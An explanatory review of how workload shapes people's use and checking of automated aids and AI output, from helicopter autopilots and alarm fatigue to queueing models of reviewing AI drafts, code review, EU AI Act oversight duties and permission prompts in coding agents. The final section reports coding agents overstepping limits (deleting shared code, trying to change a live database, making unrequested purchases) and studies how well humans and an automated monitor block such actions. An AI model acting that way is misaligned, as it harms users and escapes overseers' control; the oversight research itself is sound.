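The trial also measured the number of readings, not how busy each radiologist was. At 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200, the same staff could screen almost 80% more women at their old pace and be as busy as before, or screen the same number and spend longer on each mammogram. The trial did not compare these two uses of the time saved, so it doesn't show whether a lighter load would help radiologists catch the cancers that the software misses.

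## When busy people leave an aid unused or reject its advice

The Swedish screening software scored mammograms without any work from the radiologists. Users of many other aids have to switch them on, give them instructions, read the output and decide what to do when it conflicts with their own view. A person with several other tasks may have good reason not to use such an aid.

### An autopilot that took too long to engage

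Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, analysed a case of this kind. Five people each ran 30-minute missions alone in a simulator. They flew a scout helicopter over partly forested land, looking for cargo and enemy craft, and typed instructions to four other helicopters. The scout coasted to a stop when nobody was flying it, so they lost flying time whenever they typed without the autopilot on.

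The autopilot flew the scout to any point the person marked on a map. It reached only 75% of the scout's top speed and burned more fuel, so a good pilot did better by hand when there was nothing to type. The designers expected people to switch it on before typing and take over afterwards, but nobody did. Two people used the autopilot almost all the time and one hardly ever used it. The other two used both modes, but were no more likely to have the autopilot on while typing than at other times.

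Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and most typing jobs took 5 to 15. Some commands were also urgent, and a delay made the person more likely to lose a helicopter for the rest of the mission.

Kirlik built a mathematical model to find the best strategy. In the model, flying on autopilot earns 1 point per second. Flying by hand earns *M* points per second, but nothing during typing. Engaging the autopilot takes *T* seconds, and disengaging it takes one second. A typing job lasts 10 seconds on average and comes up after 40 seconds without one. Each second of delay to the typing subtracts *P* points.

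Kirlik solved the model with an algorithm, but the average points per second also follow from adding up one cycle of flying and typing:

always autopilot = 1

always manual = 40*M*/50 = 0.8*M*

switching = (40*M* + 10 − *PT*)/(51 + *T*)

A person who switches earns 40*M* by flying by hand and 10 from the autopilot while typing, minus the penalty for delay. Each cycle lasts 50 seconds plus the time spent engaging and disengaging the autopilot. The table gives results for someone who flies 1.4 times as well as the autopilot.

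| Seconds to engage | Penalty per second of delay | Always autopilot | Always manual | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.44 |

Kirlik put the actual engagement time at about 8 seconds. With an engagement time that long, switching has no benefit even when delay carries no penalty, and it is by far the worst strategy when delay is penalized. The autopilot worked, but it took too long to engage for the job its designers had in mind.

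The effect of a heavier load depends on whether people can leave the aid running. Suppose typing jobs come up after 10 seconds instead of 40, the autopilot takes 8 seconds to engage, and there is no penalty for delay. The same person would then earn 0.70 by always flying by hand, 0.83 by switching and 1 by leaving the autopilot on. More work therefore favors leaving an aid on over switching it on and off, even for someone who flies much better than it does.

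The model shows that these people could have been acting sensibly, but not that they were weighing these drawbacks. Kirlik could not measure the penalty for delay precisely. The two people who used both modes seemed to fly by hand when they had to get close to cargo, because the map cursor was too coarse to mark the exact spot. Only one of the five left the autopilot almost unused, so the experiment is better evidence about the drawbacks of switching than about underreliance. But Berg and Sheridan had found in 1985 that people flying a simulated aircraft were reluctant to use an autopilot because engaging it took too much time and effort.

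### Choosing to switch on an aid

Parasuraman and Riley concluded that workload, trust and risk can all influence whether someone uses an optional aid, but that these factors interact and people differ too much to predict reliably who will use one. In a 1996 study cited in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), Riley found that students preferred manual control even when it was clearly not the best strategy.

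They also describe experiments by Lee and Moray, whose participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. Each of its three subsystems could run manually or automatically, and switching between the two modes was easy. Participants still rarely changed their initial choice within a session, even after a subsystem failed. Their use of automation depended on how they rated its ability compared with their own.

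Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, argues that aids people must switch on should be considered separately from aids that are always running. When an aid is always running, people generally depend on it more as their task gets harder. Patton cites a 2011 study of younger and older adults by McBride, Rogers and Fisk as part of the evidence for this, though two studies from 2022 suggest the opposite. In the few earlier experiments where people had to choose to use an aid, task difficulty made no difference, and use depended on how far people's trust in the aid exceeded their confidence in themselves.

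Patton ran three experiments to find out why. In the first, people managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task, with a lighter or a heavier workload. They used the aid more when they trusted it more and themselves less. Workload didn't affect their use of the aid, possibly because it didn't affect their self-confidence either. If people switch on an aid because they doubt they can cope, extra work that doesn't lower their confidence shouldn't change their choice.

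In the second experiment, people had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Use of the aid differed between the easiest and hardest levels, so earlier experiments may have missed an effect because their easy and hard versions were too similar. In the third, perceived workload influenced use of the aid, as did changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence. An employer who adds a task may therefore see no change in the use of an optional aid until staff feel that their workload has increased.

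Studies of always-running aids have also produced conflicting results, partly because they measure different behaviour. In a 2019 experiment by Chien and colleagues, which Patton reviews, people with a heavier workload accepted an aid's warnings more often, but those with a lighter workload were more willing to rely on the absence of a warning. In a 2018 experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, people looked at an automated task less as their workload rose, but their trust in the automation also fell, so greater trust does not explain the reduced monitoring.

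### Rejecting an aid that does better

People also reject good aids for reasons that have little to do with workload. In 1999, Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each. About half contained a camouflaged soldier. The students said whether they had seen one, rated their confidence and then saw the answer from a computer aid called a "contrast detector". At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen photographs. Each correct answer earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons.

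Of the students who had just learned that the aid had made far fewer errors than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and others, 67% did so after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

The students had finished the task and only had to say whose answers should count. This took no effort, so workload can't explain their choice. Low expectations of computers don't explain it either. Before starting, students in the same research expected the aid to make about 14 errors in 200 photographs, compared with 46 for a human helper.

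Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people compare an aid's ability with their own and tend to overrate their own. Nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Some felt they ought to be paid for their own work. That is a reason to reject the aid's answers as the basis for payment, but not to ignore its advice in a real search. Students were less likely to reject the aid when they were shown its superior results, either after every photograph or at the end.

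When other students saw the aid's answer before giving their own, they erred in about 27% of the cases where the aid was wrong and 13% of those where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that overreliance was the more likely mistake. This is true for each case, but the total number of each mistake also depends on how often the aid is right. If the same rates held for an aid that was right on 180 of 200 photographs, people would make about five errors by following it and 23 by overruling it. With a good aid, underreliance can therefore cause more errors than overreliance, even if people seldom reject correct advice.

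In their theory, workload usually increases reliance, because extra tasks and fatigue make it harder to do a job by hand. They make an exception for when switching between ways of working takes a lot of effort, which they call cognitive overhead. People will then keep working the way they started, whether by hand or with the aid. This fits Kirlik's model and might help explain why Lee and Moray's participants seldom switched, although switching was easy in their plant.

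They also predict that people will work harder and use an aid less when failure would have very serious consequences, and cite interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. The soldiers' behaviour fits the prediction, but they might have turned the systems off for other reasons, such as false alarms.

### Too many false alarms

People can't choose when an alert arrives, and each one takes time to assess. Parasuraman and Riley blame many false alarms on designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If *p* is the share of cases that are dangerous, *h* the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm and *f* the share of safe cases that do, then

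share of alarms that are true = *ph*/(*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose an alarm catches 99% of dangerous prescriptions and goes off for 5% of safe ones. If one prescription in 100 is dangerous, about 17% of the alarms are true. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 2% are. At 20 seconds per alarm, a doctor would spend about two minutes on alarms for each dangerous prescription caught in the first case and about 17 minutes in the second. A busy doctor therefore has much more reason to ignore the alarm in the second case, even though it is equally sensitive in both.

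Patton notes that people exposed to many false alarms respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. When an aid misses events, people become less willing to accept its silence as a sign that all is well. If designers make an alarm more sensitive so that it misses fewer dangers, the added false alarms may cause people to miss more of the dangers it reports.

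Some people respond to about the same share of alarms as they think are true, which psychologists call probability matching. This is a poor strategy unless they can tell which alarms are true. If a quarter of alarms are true and someone responds to a quarter of them at random, they will miss three-quarters of the real dangers and waste three-quarters of their responses on false alarms. They would do better to answer every alarm if a missed danger is serious enough, or none if it isn't. Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that telling people how trustworthy an alarm was reduced the cry-wolf effect, but telling them is a useful remedy only if the alarm is fairly trustworthy.

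Clinicians are also less likely to accept a recommendation when they receive a lot of them. Ancker and colleagues (2017), cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), attribute the drop to alert fatigue. But a low acceptance rate alone doesn't show that clinicians are ignoring good advice. If ten of 100 medication alerts matter and doctors override 90, they may have accepted all ten that matter or, if they chose at random, only about one. A hospital needs someone to judge a sample of the overrides to find out which.

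### When an AI sometimes withholds advice

Comparing advice with one's own judgement takes effort, even when the advice is good. In a 2022 field study by Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists in two of three departments found this so demanding that they stopped using the AI's input in their final judgements. Wolczynski and colleagues tested in an online experiment whether an AI that gave advice less often would keep users' attention.

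The 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest or which credit card to choose. Two of the options in each decision were equally good and the others were clearly worse. People chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer, but they never learned whether they were right.

One group had an AI that advised on every decision. The other group read that their AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions, picked at random, it displayed "No advice available." On two of the same four decisions, the first group's AI recommended a good option that the person hadn't chosen. On the last two decisions, both groups' AIs always recommended such an option.

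| Self-rated financial skill | AI | Accepted advice on the last two decisions | Reported burden (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | Always advised | 38.2% | 2.64 |
| Top 30% | Sometimes withheld advice | 53.3% | 2.14 |
| Others | Always advised | 73.4% | 2.81 |
| Others | Sometimes withheld advice | 68.1% | 2.81 |

People who considered themselves skilled accepted more advice and reported less burden when the AI sometimes withheld it. The others reported no change in burden and accepted slightly less advice when the AI did this, though the difference in acceptance could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to the missing advice.

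When the AI always gave advice, acceptance among self-rated experts who had chosen a poor option fell from 57% to 41% over the session. When it sometimes withheld advice, acceptance was 61% before the first gap and 67% afterwards. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that the gaps prevented a decline rather than making experts more receptive than at the start. The evidence for the decline is borderline (p = 0.082) and comes from a small part of the data.

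They also attribute the experts' response to the lighter burden of weighing advice. By their own estimate, however, the lighter burden raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15. People also rated the burden after making all their decisions, so those who had rejected a lot of advice may have remembered the process as more tiring.

People whose AI always gave advice received more recommendations than the other group, but they also sometimes had to consider swapping one good option for another, which might make anyone lose interest in advice. The researchers found no sign that disagreements with the AI caused the decline, but withholding advice only when it wouldn't be useful might still have a different effect from withholding it at random.

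Rejecting the advice was also harmless for anyone who had already chosen a good option, so the 38% acceptance rate makes underreliance look more common than it was. But an AI that sometimes withheld advice improved the final accuracy of the self-rated experts more than that of the others, which suggests that some of these experts had been rejecting advice they needed.

Everyone made the same number of decisions, and no one had a deadline, so the experiment tests the burden of the advice itself, not whether people reject more advice when they have more other work. If withholding two recommendations in a 15-minute session really makes this much difference, the effect could be large for someone who receives dozens a day, but people might also get used to receiving that many.

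### When load pushes people towards an aid or away from it

Busy people can have good reasons either to use an aid more or to use it less. Let *b* be the aid's effect on the quality of the result, *s* the seconds of work it saves, *e* the seconds needed to use it and *w* the value of a second of the person's time, in the same units as *b*. The aid is worth using when

*b* + *w*(*s* − *e*) > 0

A heavier load raises *w*, because each second is taken from something else. Load therefore makes an aid more attractive if it saves more time than it uses, and less attractive, however accurate it is, if it uses more time than it saves.

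| Aid (invented numbers) | Effect on quality | Seconds saved | Seconds to use | Net value, light load (*w* = 1) | Net value, heavy load (*w* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice after the person has decided | +30 | 0 | 15 | +15 | −15 |
| Mediocre aid that does the whole job | −60 | 60 | 15 | −15 | +75 |

The same person might sensibly ignore good advice and use a mediocre aid on a busy day, and do the reverse on a quiet one.

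This calculation assumes that people spend the time needed to use an aid properly. They can save most of that time by either ignoring the advice or accepting it without thinking. Load makes both shortcuts more tempting, and people's choice between them should depend partly on which is easier. In the engine-monitoring experiments, the software corrected the faults it detected, so people who did nothing were relying on it. In the finance experiment, people's original answers were already filled in when the advice appeared, so those who did nothing were rejecting it.

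When people have no time to check advice, whether they accept or dismiss it should also depend on whether they trust the aid or themselves more. Load should therefore push people towards an aid that is already running, saves them work and seems more capable than they are, and away from one that they must switch on, that adds a step to a decision they have already made, or that has raised many false alarms.

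Experimenters could test the role of effort by giving people the same advice under light and heavy loads. For half of them, the preset answer would be the advice, and for the rest it would be their own first answer. If the effort explanation is right, a heavier load should make people accept the advice more often when it is the preset and less often when their own answer is.

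## Review queues: why congested reviewers check less

Every minute spent checking one case delays the cases waiting behind it, so a reviewer with a long queue has a reason to check less, even if they are alert and know exactly how often the aid is wrong. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) describes a mathematical model of a team that reviews AI-written drafts while more keep arriving. The drafts could be code, legal documents, insurance claims or replies to customers.

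A similar trade-off determines the optimal interval for checking a machine, but there each check has a fixed cost. In a queue, a check delays more tasks when more are waiting, and the number waiting depends on how long people spend checking.

### How long to review a draft

In the model, tasks arrive at random times, and the arrival rate is the average number per hour. AI drafts each one, which takes almost no human time. A reviewer glances at the draft, judges the risk that it contains an error and decides how long to spend on a proper review. If an error gets through, the task may come back as rework, such as a correction or a complaint, which takes more of the same team's time.

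A longer review catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. If π is the perceived risk and *r* is the review time in hours, the chance that the draft contains an error that survives review is

risk left = π*e*^(−κ*r*)

where κ is the effectiveness of review. With κ at 2, the first half-hour removes about 63% of the risk, and the second removes 63% of what remains.

An escaped error costs *K*. An hour of the reviewer's time costs θ, which measures the harm from delaying other tasks, not the reviewer's wages, and so rises as the queue grows. The reviewer chooses *r* to minimise the sum of the two costs:

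cost = θ*r* + *K*π*e*^(−κ*r*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *r*, θ − κ*K*π*e*^(−κ*r*), equal to zero gives

*r* = (1/κ) ln(κ*K*π/θ)

This is positive only if π is greater than θ/(κ*K*). If a draft's π is below that threshold, even the first minute of review would do more harm through delay than it would prevent by catching errors, so the reviewer passes the draft after a glance.

Bartolucci and Vivo work through an example in which κ and *K* are both 2 and θ is either 0.426 or 1.316. The table applies their rule to four drafts.

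| Perceived risk | Review time, θ = 0.426 | Risk left | Review time, θ = 1.316 | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 5% | None | 5% |
| 20% | 0.32 hours | 11% | None | 20% |
| 40% | 0.66 hours | 11% | 0.10 hours | 33% |
| 80% | 1.01 hours | 11% | 0.44 hours | 33% |

When θ rises, the threshold goes up from about 11% to 33%, and a draft with a 40% risk gets 6 minutes of review instead of 40. Every draft that gets a review ends up with the same risk, because the reviewer stops once the remaining risk falls to the threshold. The increase in θ shortens every review that still happens by 34 minutes, so a very risky draft keeps a larger share of its review time than a moderately risky one.

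### Why riskier work can get less scrutiny

The arrival rate is 0.75 tasks per hour at both values of θ, but risky drafts are more common in the second case. Risky drafts take longer to review and lead to more rework, which averages an hour and a half per escaped error. The average task therefore needs 0.83 hours of attention instead of 0.67.

For a team that can supply one hour of attention per hour, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before anyone starts on a task:

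wait = λ*q*/(2(1 − λτ))

Here λ is the arrival rate, τ is the average attention time a task needs, including rework, and *q* is the average of the squared attention times. Squaring gives extra weight to the longest tasks, which hold up everything behind them. With the riskier drafts, *q* rises from about 1.00 to 1.77, and the average wait grows from 45 to 105 minutes.

At a fixed arrival rate, θ is proportional to *q*/(1 − λτ)². The longer tasks raise *q* by 78%, and the loss of spare capacity raises 1/(1 − λτ)² by 74%, so θ roughly triples. Reviewers then become more willing to pass a risky draft just when risky drafts have become more common. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that busy periods often bring both more cases and harder ones, which would raise θ further.

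Reviewers on the team with the riskier drafts would pass a draft with a 30% risk of error, even though the team is busy only 62% of the time. One reason is that this example sets *K*, the harm from an error, at only four times the harm from keeping one task waiting for an hour. If *K* were ten times as large, the threshold at the same θ would be about 3%. Another reason is that the model uses a single θ based on the average state of the queue, whereas a sensible reviewer would check more carefully when nothing was waiting.

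### When AI drafts relieve an overloaded team

A fast draft saves the team time only if reviewing it and fixing the errors that escape take less attention than doing the task by hand:

review time + (chance that an error escapes × average rework) < time by hand

In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, each draft takes half an hour to review, and 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that takes about 2 hours 20 minutes to fix. The average is 0.85 hours per task, so AI reduces the load. If reviewers missed errors in more than about 21% of drafts, AI would increase it.

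Even when AI reduces the average, waits can get longer, because a few tasks with a lot of rework hold up the rest. Their formula gives these average waits:

| Tasks per hour | All by hand | All with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.9 | 5 hours | 3 hours 7 minutes |
| 1.1 | Grows without limit | 14 hours |
| 1.2 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

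With few tasks, the team has time to spare, so saving nine minutes per task matters less than avoiding long delays from rework. Near full capacity, those nine minutes matter much more. At 1.1 tasks per hour, the team can't keep up by hand but can if it uses AI for more than about 61% of tasks. At 1.2 tasks per hour, it can't keep up even if it uses AI for every task, because that would take 1.02 hours of attention per hour.

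These results depend on counting all the rework. If customers or another department deal with the errors that reviewers miss, the team's own records will show that AI saved time even if total work increased.

### What the model leaves out

Bartolucci and Vivo chose the model's values for illustration and did not test its checking rule on real reviewers. The model supports only the conclusion that people could check less under load without being tired, careless or too trusting. It doesn't show why real reviewers check less.

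Keeping *K* at 2 however long the queue gets overstates the queue's effect, because *K* can include time spent on corrections. If delays to other tasks triple the harm from spending an hour on review, they should also triple the harm from spending an hour on rework. Suppose *K* consists of 1.5 hours of rework, weighted by θ, plus a fixed amount for other harm, and equals 2 when θ is 0.426. When θ is 1.316, *K* is then about 3.3, and the threshold is about 20% instead of 33%. In this version the threshold can never exceed 33%, because above that level, skipping a minute of review creates more than a minute of expected rework.

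The reviewer in the model also weighs the organisation's whole loss from an error, which few employees have reason to do. A reviewer whose employer counts only the cases they clear might weigh only a quarter of that loss. With θ at 0.426, their threshold would be 43%, four times what the organisation would want. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that accountability for speed did not reduce errors, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

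Fatigue would make matters worse. If tiredness halved κ to 1, a reviewer with θ at 0.426 would still spend 38 minutes on a draft with a 40% risk, almost as long as before, but the risk left afterwards would be 21% instead of 11%. A manager who looked only at review times would see no problem. The Berlin students who called up every necessary reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis are an extreme case of ineffective review.

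The model also leaves out habit. Its reviewers return to thorough checking as soon as θ falls, whereas people who have learned that skipping checks does no harm might keep skipping them after the queue clears. Comparing reviews just before a rush with reviews well after it would help separate habit from the model's explanation.

Bartolucci and Vivo treat the whole team as one reviewer, although in many organisations only a few senior people can judge difficult cases. AI might then reduce the work of the junior staff who write first drafts but add to the work of the seniors who check them. A fixed threshold is also risky because someone who wants a bad draft accepted, and knows that reviewers pass anything that looks less than 33% risky, can aim just below that. Checking some drafts below the threshold at random would make this harder.

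### Evidence from code review

AI has greatly increased the amount of code that people at software companies have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests (proposed code changes). Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

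We would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention for careful review and let the remaining pull requests through. But a reviewer may also approve without comment after reading the code and finding nothing wrong. The researchers saw no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though their measures were coarse. The share of pull requests that the company merged hardly changed, but the researchers point out that this means little if reviews had become more lenient.

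The review load and the share of code written by AI also rose together, so reviewers might have been reacting to who wrote the code rather than how much there was. This is less likely because AI-written pull requests attracted more comments, which the researchers take as a sign that reviewers were more engaged with them.

If reviewers follow the checking rule, the changes they pass without comment should be the ones that look safest. Studies summarised in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that code quality did not explain which AI-written pull requests people merged without comment. This is weak evidence against the rule, because a reviewer's quick impression of risk could differ a lot from the code's measured quality. According to the same paper, a quick merge can come from either a superficial review or justified confidence.

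*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines of code have been falling in open-source AI projects. AI tends to write longer code, however, so this ratio could fall even if people commented just as much on each pull request. Stronger evidence comes from contributors who submit very large numbers of pull requests, whether or not they use AI. Their pull requests were less likely to get a human review, with the rate falling below 30%. When the analysis gave weight to contributors instead of counting every pull request equally, the gap in review rates between AI-assisted and other work disappeared. The volume of submissions may therefore matter more than whether AI wrote them, though some heavy contributors may get less review because colleagues trust them.

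In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 61% of reviewers said low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers were a problem, including 26% who called them a major one. If these submissions are riskier than average, reviewers face more tasks and riskier ones, the two changes that raise θ in the model.

### Using AI to review as well as write

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers. Of these, 82% had used AI to review code, and most thought it had improved their reviews. But the survey found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling so many pull requests. It could have missed a real benefit, because the developers who struggle most with volume may also be the most likely to use AI.

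*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that project maintainers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had more pull-request work overall after their projects adopted an AI reviewer. Contributors submitted many more pull requests in the first month. Bartolucci and Vivo's model leaves out this response because it holds the arrival rate fixed. If a tool cuts the attention each task needs by 10%, a rise in arrivals of about 11% returns the load to its original level.

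### When volume outgrows the reviewers

The clearest evidence about time per case comes from patent offices and doesn't involve AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. Afterwards, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Promotions change more than examiners' hours, but there is no obvious reason why seniority alone would make them worse at the job.

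Naito applies the ratio of time required to time available to a whole team, which is overloaded once its cases need more time than its reviewers have. Suppose a team receives 400 cases a day that need 10 minutes each, and its five reviewers each have six hours. The cases need about 67 hours and the team has 30, so it can either review 45% of them properly or give each one four and a half minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo's rule does some of both, skipping the safest cases and shortening the review of the others.

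Software can take over some of the checking. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) adds this with the formula

share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × (human capacity / human work required)

where *m* is the share of checking that software can do at any volume. The formula applies when people can't keep up. If software does 20% of the checking and people can cover half of the rest, the team checks 60% overall. If the volume then doubles, the figure falls to 40%. This describes how much checking takes place, not how many errors remain, which also depends on whether people choose the right cases.

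Hiring more reviewers gives only temporary relief if the volume keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the point at which they fall behind by only 2.6 years (ln 2/ln 1.3). Patent offices, courts and scientific journals are especially likely to fall behind because they can't control how much people submit. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received about 2.7 times as many applications as in the month before, which the trade press linked to AI.

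Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review, based on features that a clerk or computer can count, such as the number of claims and pages in a patent application. This protects reviewers' time, but it makes some honest applicants wait, and a short application can still be hard to judge. The case for a limit also depends on the workload continuing to grow at an assumed rate. A hospital whose AI reads scans for a stable number of patients may need only a few more staff.

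### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. *Article 14* requires companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it.

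The other, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". But the article leaves organisations free to organise their own resources when they carry out the supplier's oversight measures.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. A regulator could still decide that someone with ten seconds per case can't oversee a system effectively, or that "necessary support" includes enough colleagues to share the work. An employer could reply that staffing is its own decision. Naito observes that Article 14 presumes reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, which becomes doubtful as a queue grows.

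Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness would not change the behaviour of the reviewers in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, who already know the risks and skip some drafts because other tasks are waiting. The article also requires at least two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. Unless the employer adds staff, this requirement doubles the number of reviews and halves the time available for each.

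The Act does offer one way to limit workload. Suppliers can specify oversight measures for their customers to carry out, and customers must follow the instructions for use. A supplier could therefore state that nobody should review more than, say, 20 cases an hour. But suppliers have little commercial reason to set such a limit, because it would make their product look less efficient than a competitor's.

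None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July.

| High-risk systems | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

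Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An overloaded reviewer could therefore keep using an older system for years without protection from these articles.

Guidance could still fill the gap on workload. The European Union's July amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying both articles. According to Bollard, King and colleagues' *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), the draft guidance the Commission published in May covered only which systems count as high-risk. Technical standards could also set limits, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management.

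Regulators could ask for evidence of workload without setting the same limit for every job. Organisations must already plan to keep logs from their high-risk systems for at least six months. If those logs recorded when each case arrived, when a reviewer opened it and what they decided, an inspector could see whether reviews became shorter and rejections rarer as the queue grew.

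## Permission prompts in coding agents

Developers who use coding agents judge existing code, as pull-request reviewers do, but they must also judge actions that haven't happened yet, often while they are busy with something else. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and changing files and running commands on a computer. The developer describes a task, and the agent works step by step until it finishes or the developer stops it.

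Some of these steps can do harm that never appears in the finished code. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that one agent used by its staff misread an instruction and deleted shared versions of a project's code, and another tried to change a live database. To prevent such mistakes, an agent can stop before a risky step and show a permission prompt asking the developer to approve or reject it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that Claude and OpenAI's Codex asked for the user's approval by default.

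For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 coding agent sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. The agents took about 2 million actions, or roughly 110 per session, and more than 45% of these were operating system commands. An agent that asked permission for every command would show about 50 prompts per session. If each prompt took 30 seconds to read properly, the developer would spend 25 minutes reading them.

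Approval fatigue is a decline in attention to approval requests after a developer has seen many of them. Developers who aren't tired also have reasons to stop reading the requests, since nearly all are harmless and each one delays the agent.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code for individual and team customers, with a second AI model reviewing risky actions in place of the developer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the company's experiment comparing this check with human approval.

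A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table is calculated by subtraction.

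| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The check alone would have stopped 937 commands, and letting either the tester or the check stop a command would have raised the total to only 943. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a backup was most needed.

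Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop may reflect approval fatigue, but it can explain only a few of the misses. If testers had kept catching 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have approved 874. Most testers missed dangerous commands from the start, perhaps because they had already learned to click through prompts in their own work.

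The decline may reflect which testers reached the later prompts rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, or how long each session lasted. Suppose that 17% of testers read every prompt and always catch the dangerous command, while the rest never do. Careful readers work more slowly, so they might make up only 5% of the testers who get through 50 prompts. Detection would then fall from 17% to 5% without anyone becoming less attentive. To rule this out, the experimenters could have randomly assigned each tester to see the command at either the fifth or the sixtieth prompt, for example, and made sure that everyone reached the sixtieth.

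The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in an environment set up for the study, where a deleted file was nobody's real work. Developers might read more carefully before letting an agent run commands on their own projects. Unlike the engine-monitoring experiments, this one also had no group whose only task was checking, so we can't tell how many testers were too busy coding to read the command and how many read it without recognising the danger.

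Anthropic was justifying a product change, and it does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in this experiment. The check is unlikely to have caught 89% of the 1,053 simply by blocking almost everything, because in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. It did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17% of them.

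### When people catch more

People who see fewer, simpler prompts can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the day's tasks required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unnecessary actions.

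The prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unnecessary, so people had good reason to read the prompts. Whether a lounge pass is unwanted also depends more on personal preference than whether a command is dangerous. The two experiments therefore don't show that ordinary consumers are better supervisors than professional testers.

Yan also tested whether fewer prompts help. For a second group, software approved eight of the 18 actions, all of them necessary, and asked people about the other ten. This group spent an average of 12 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 seconds for people who saw all 18, but blocked 53.9% of the unnecessary actions, which was no improvement. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if an agent asked 20 times instead of 200.

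### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve them by reflex. The rate is weak evidence for this. If 10 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a person who checked every prompt and rejected only those 10 would still approve 99%.

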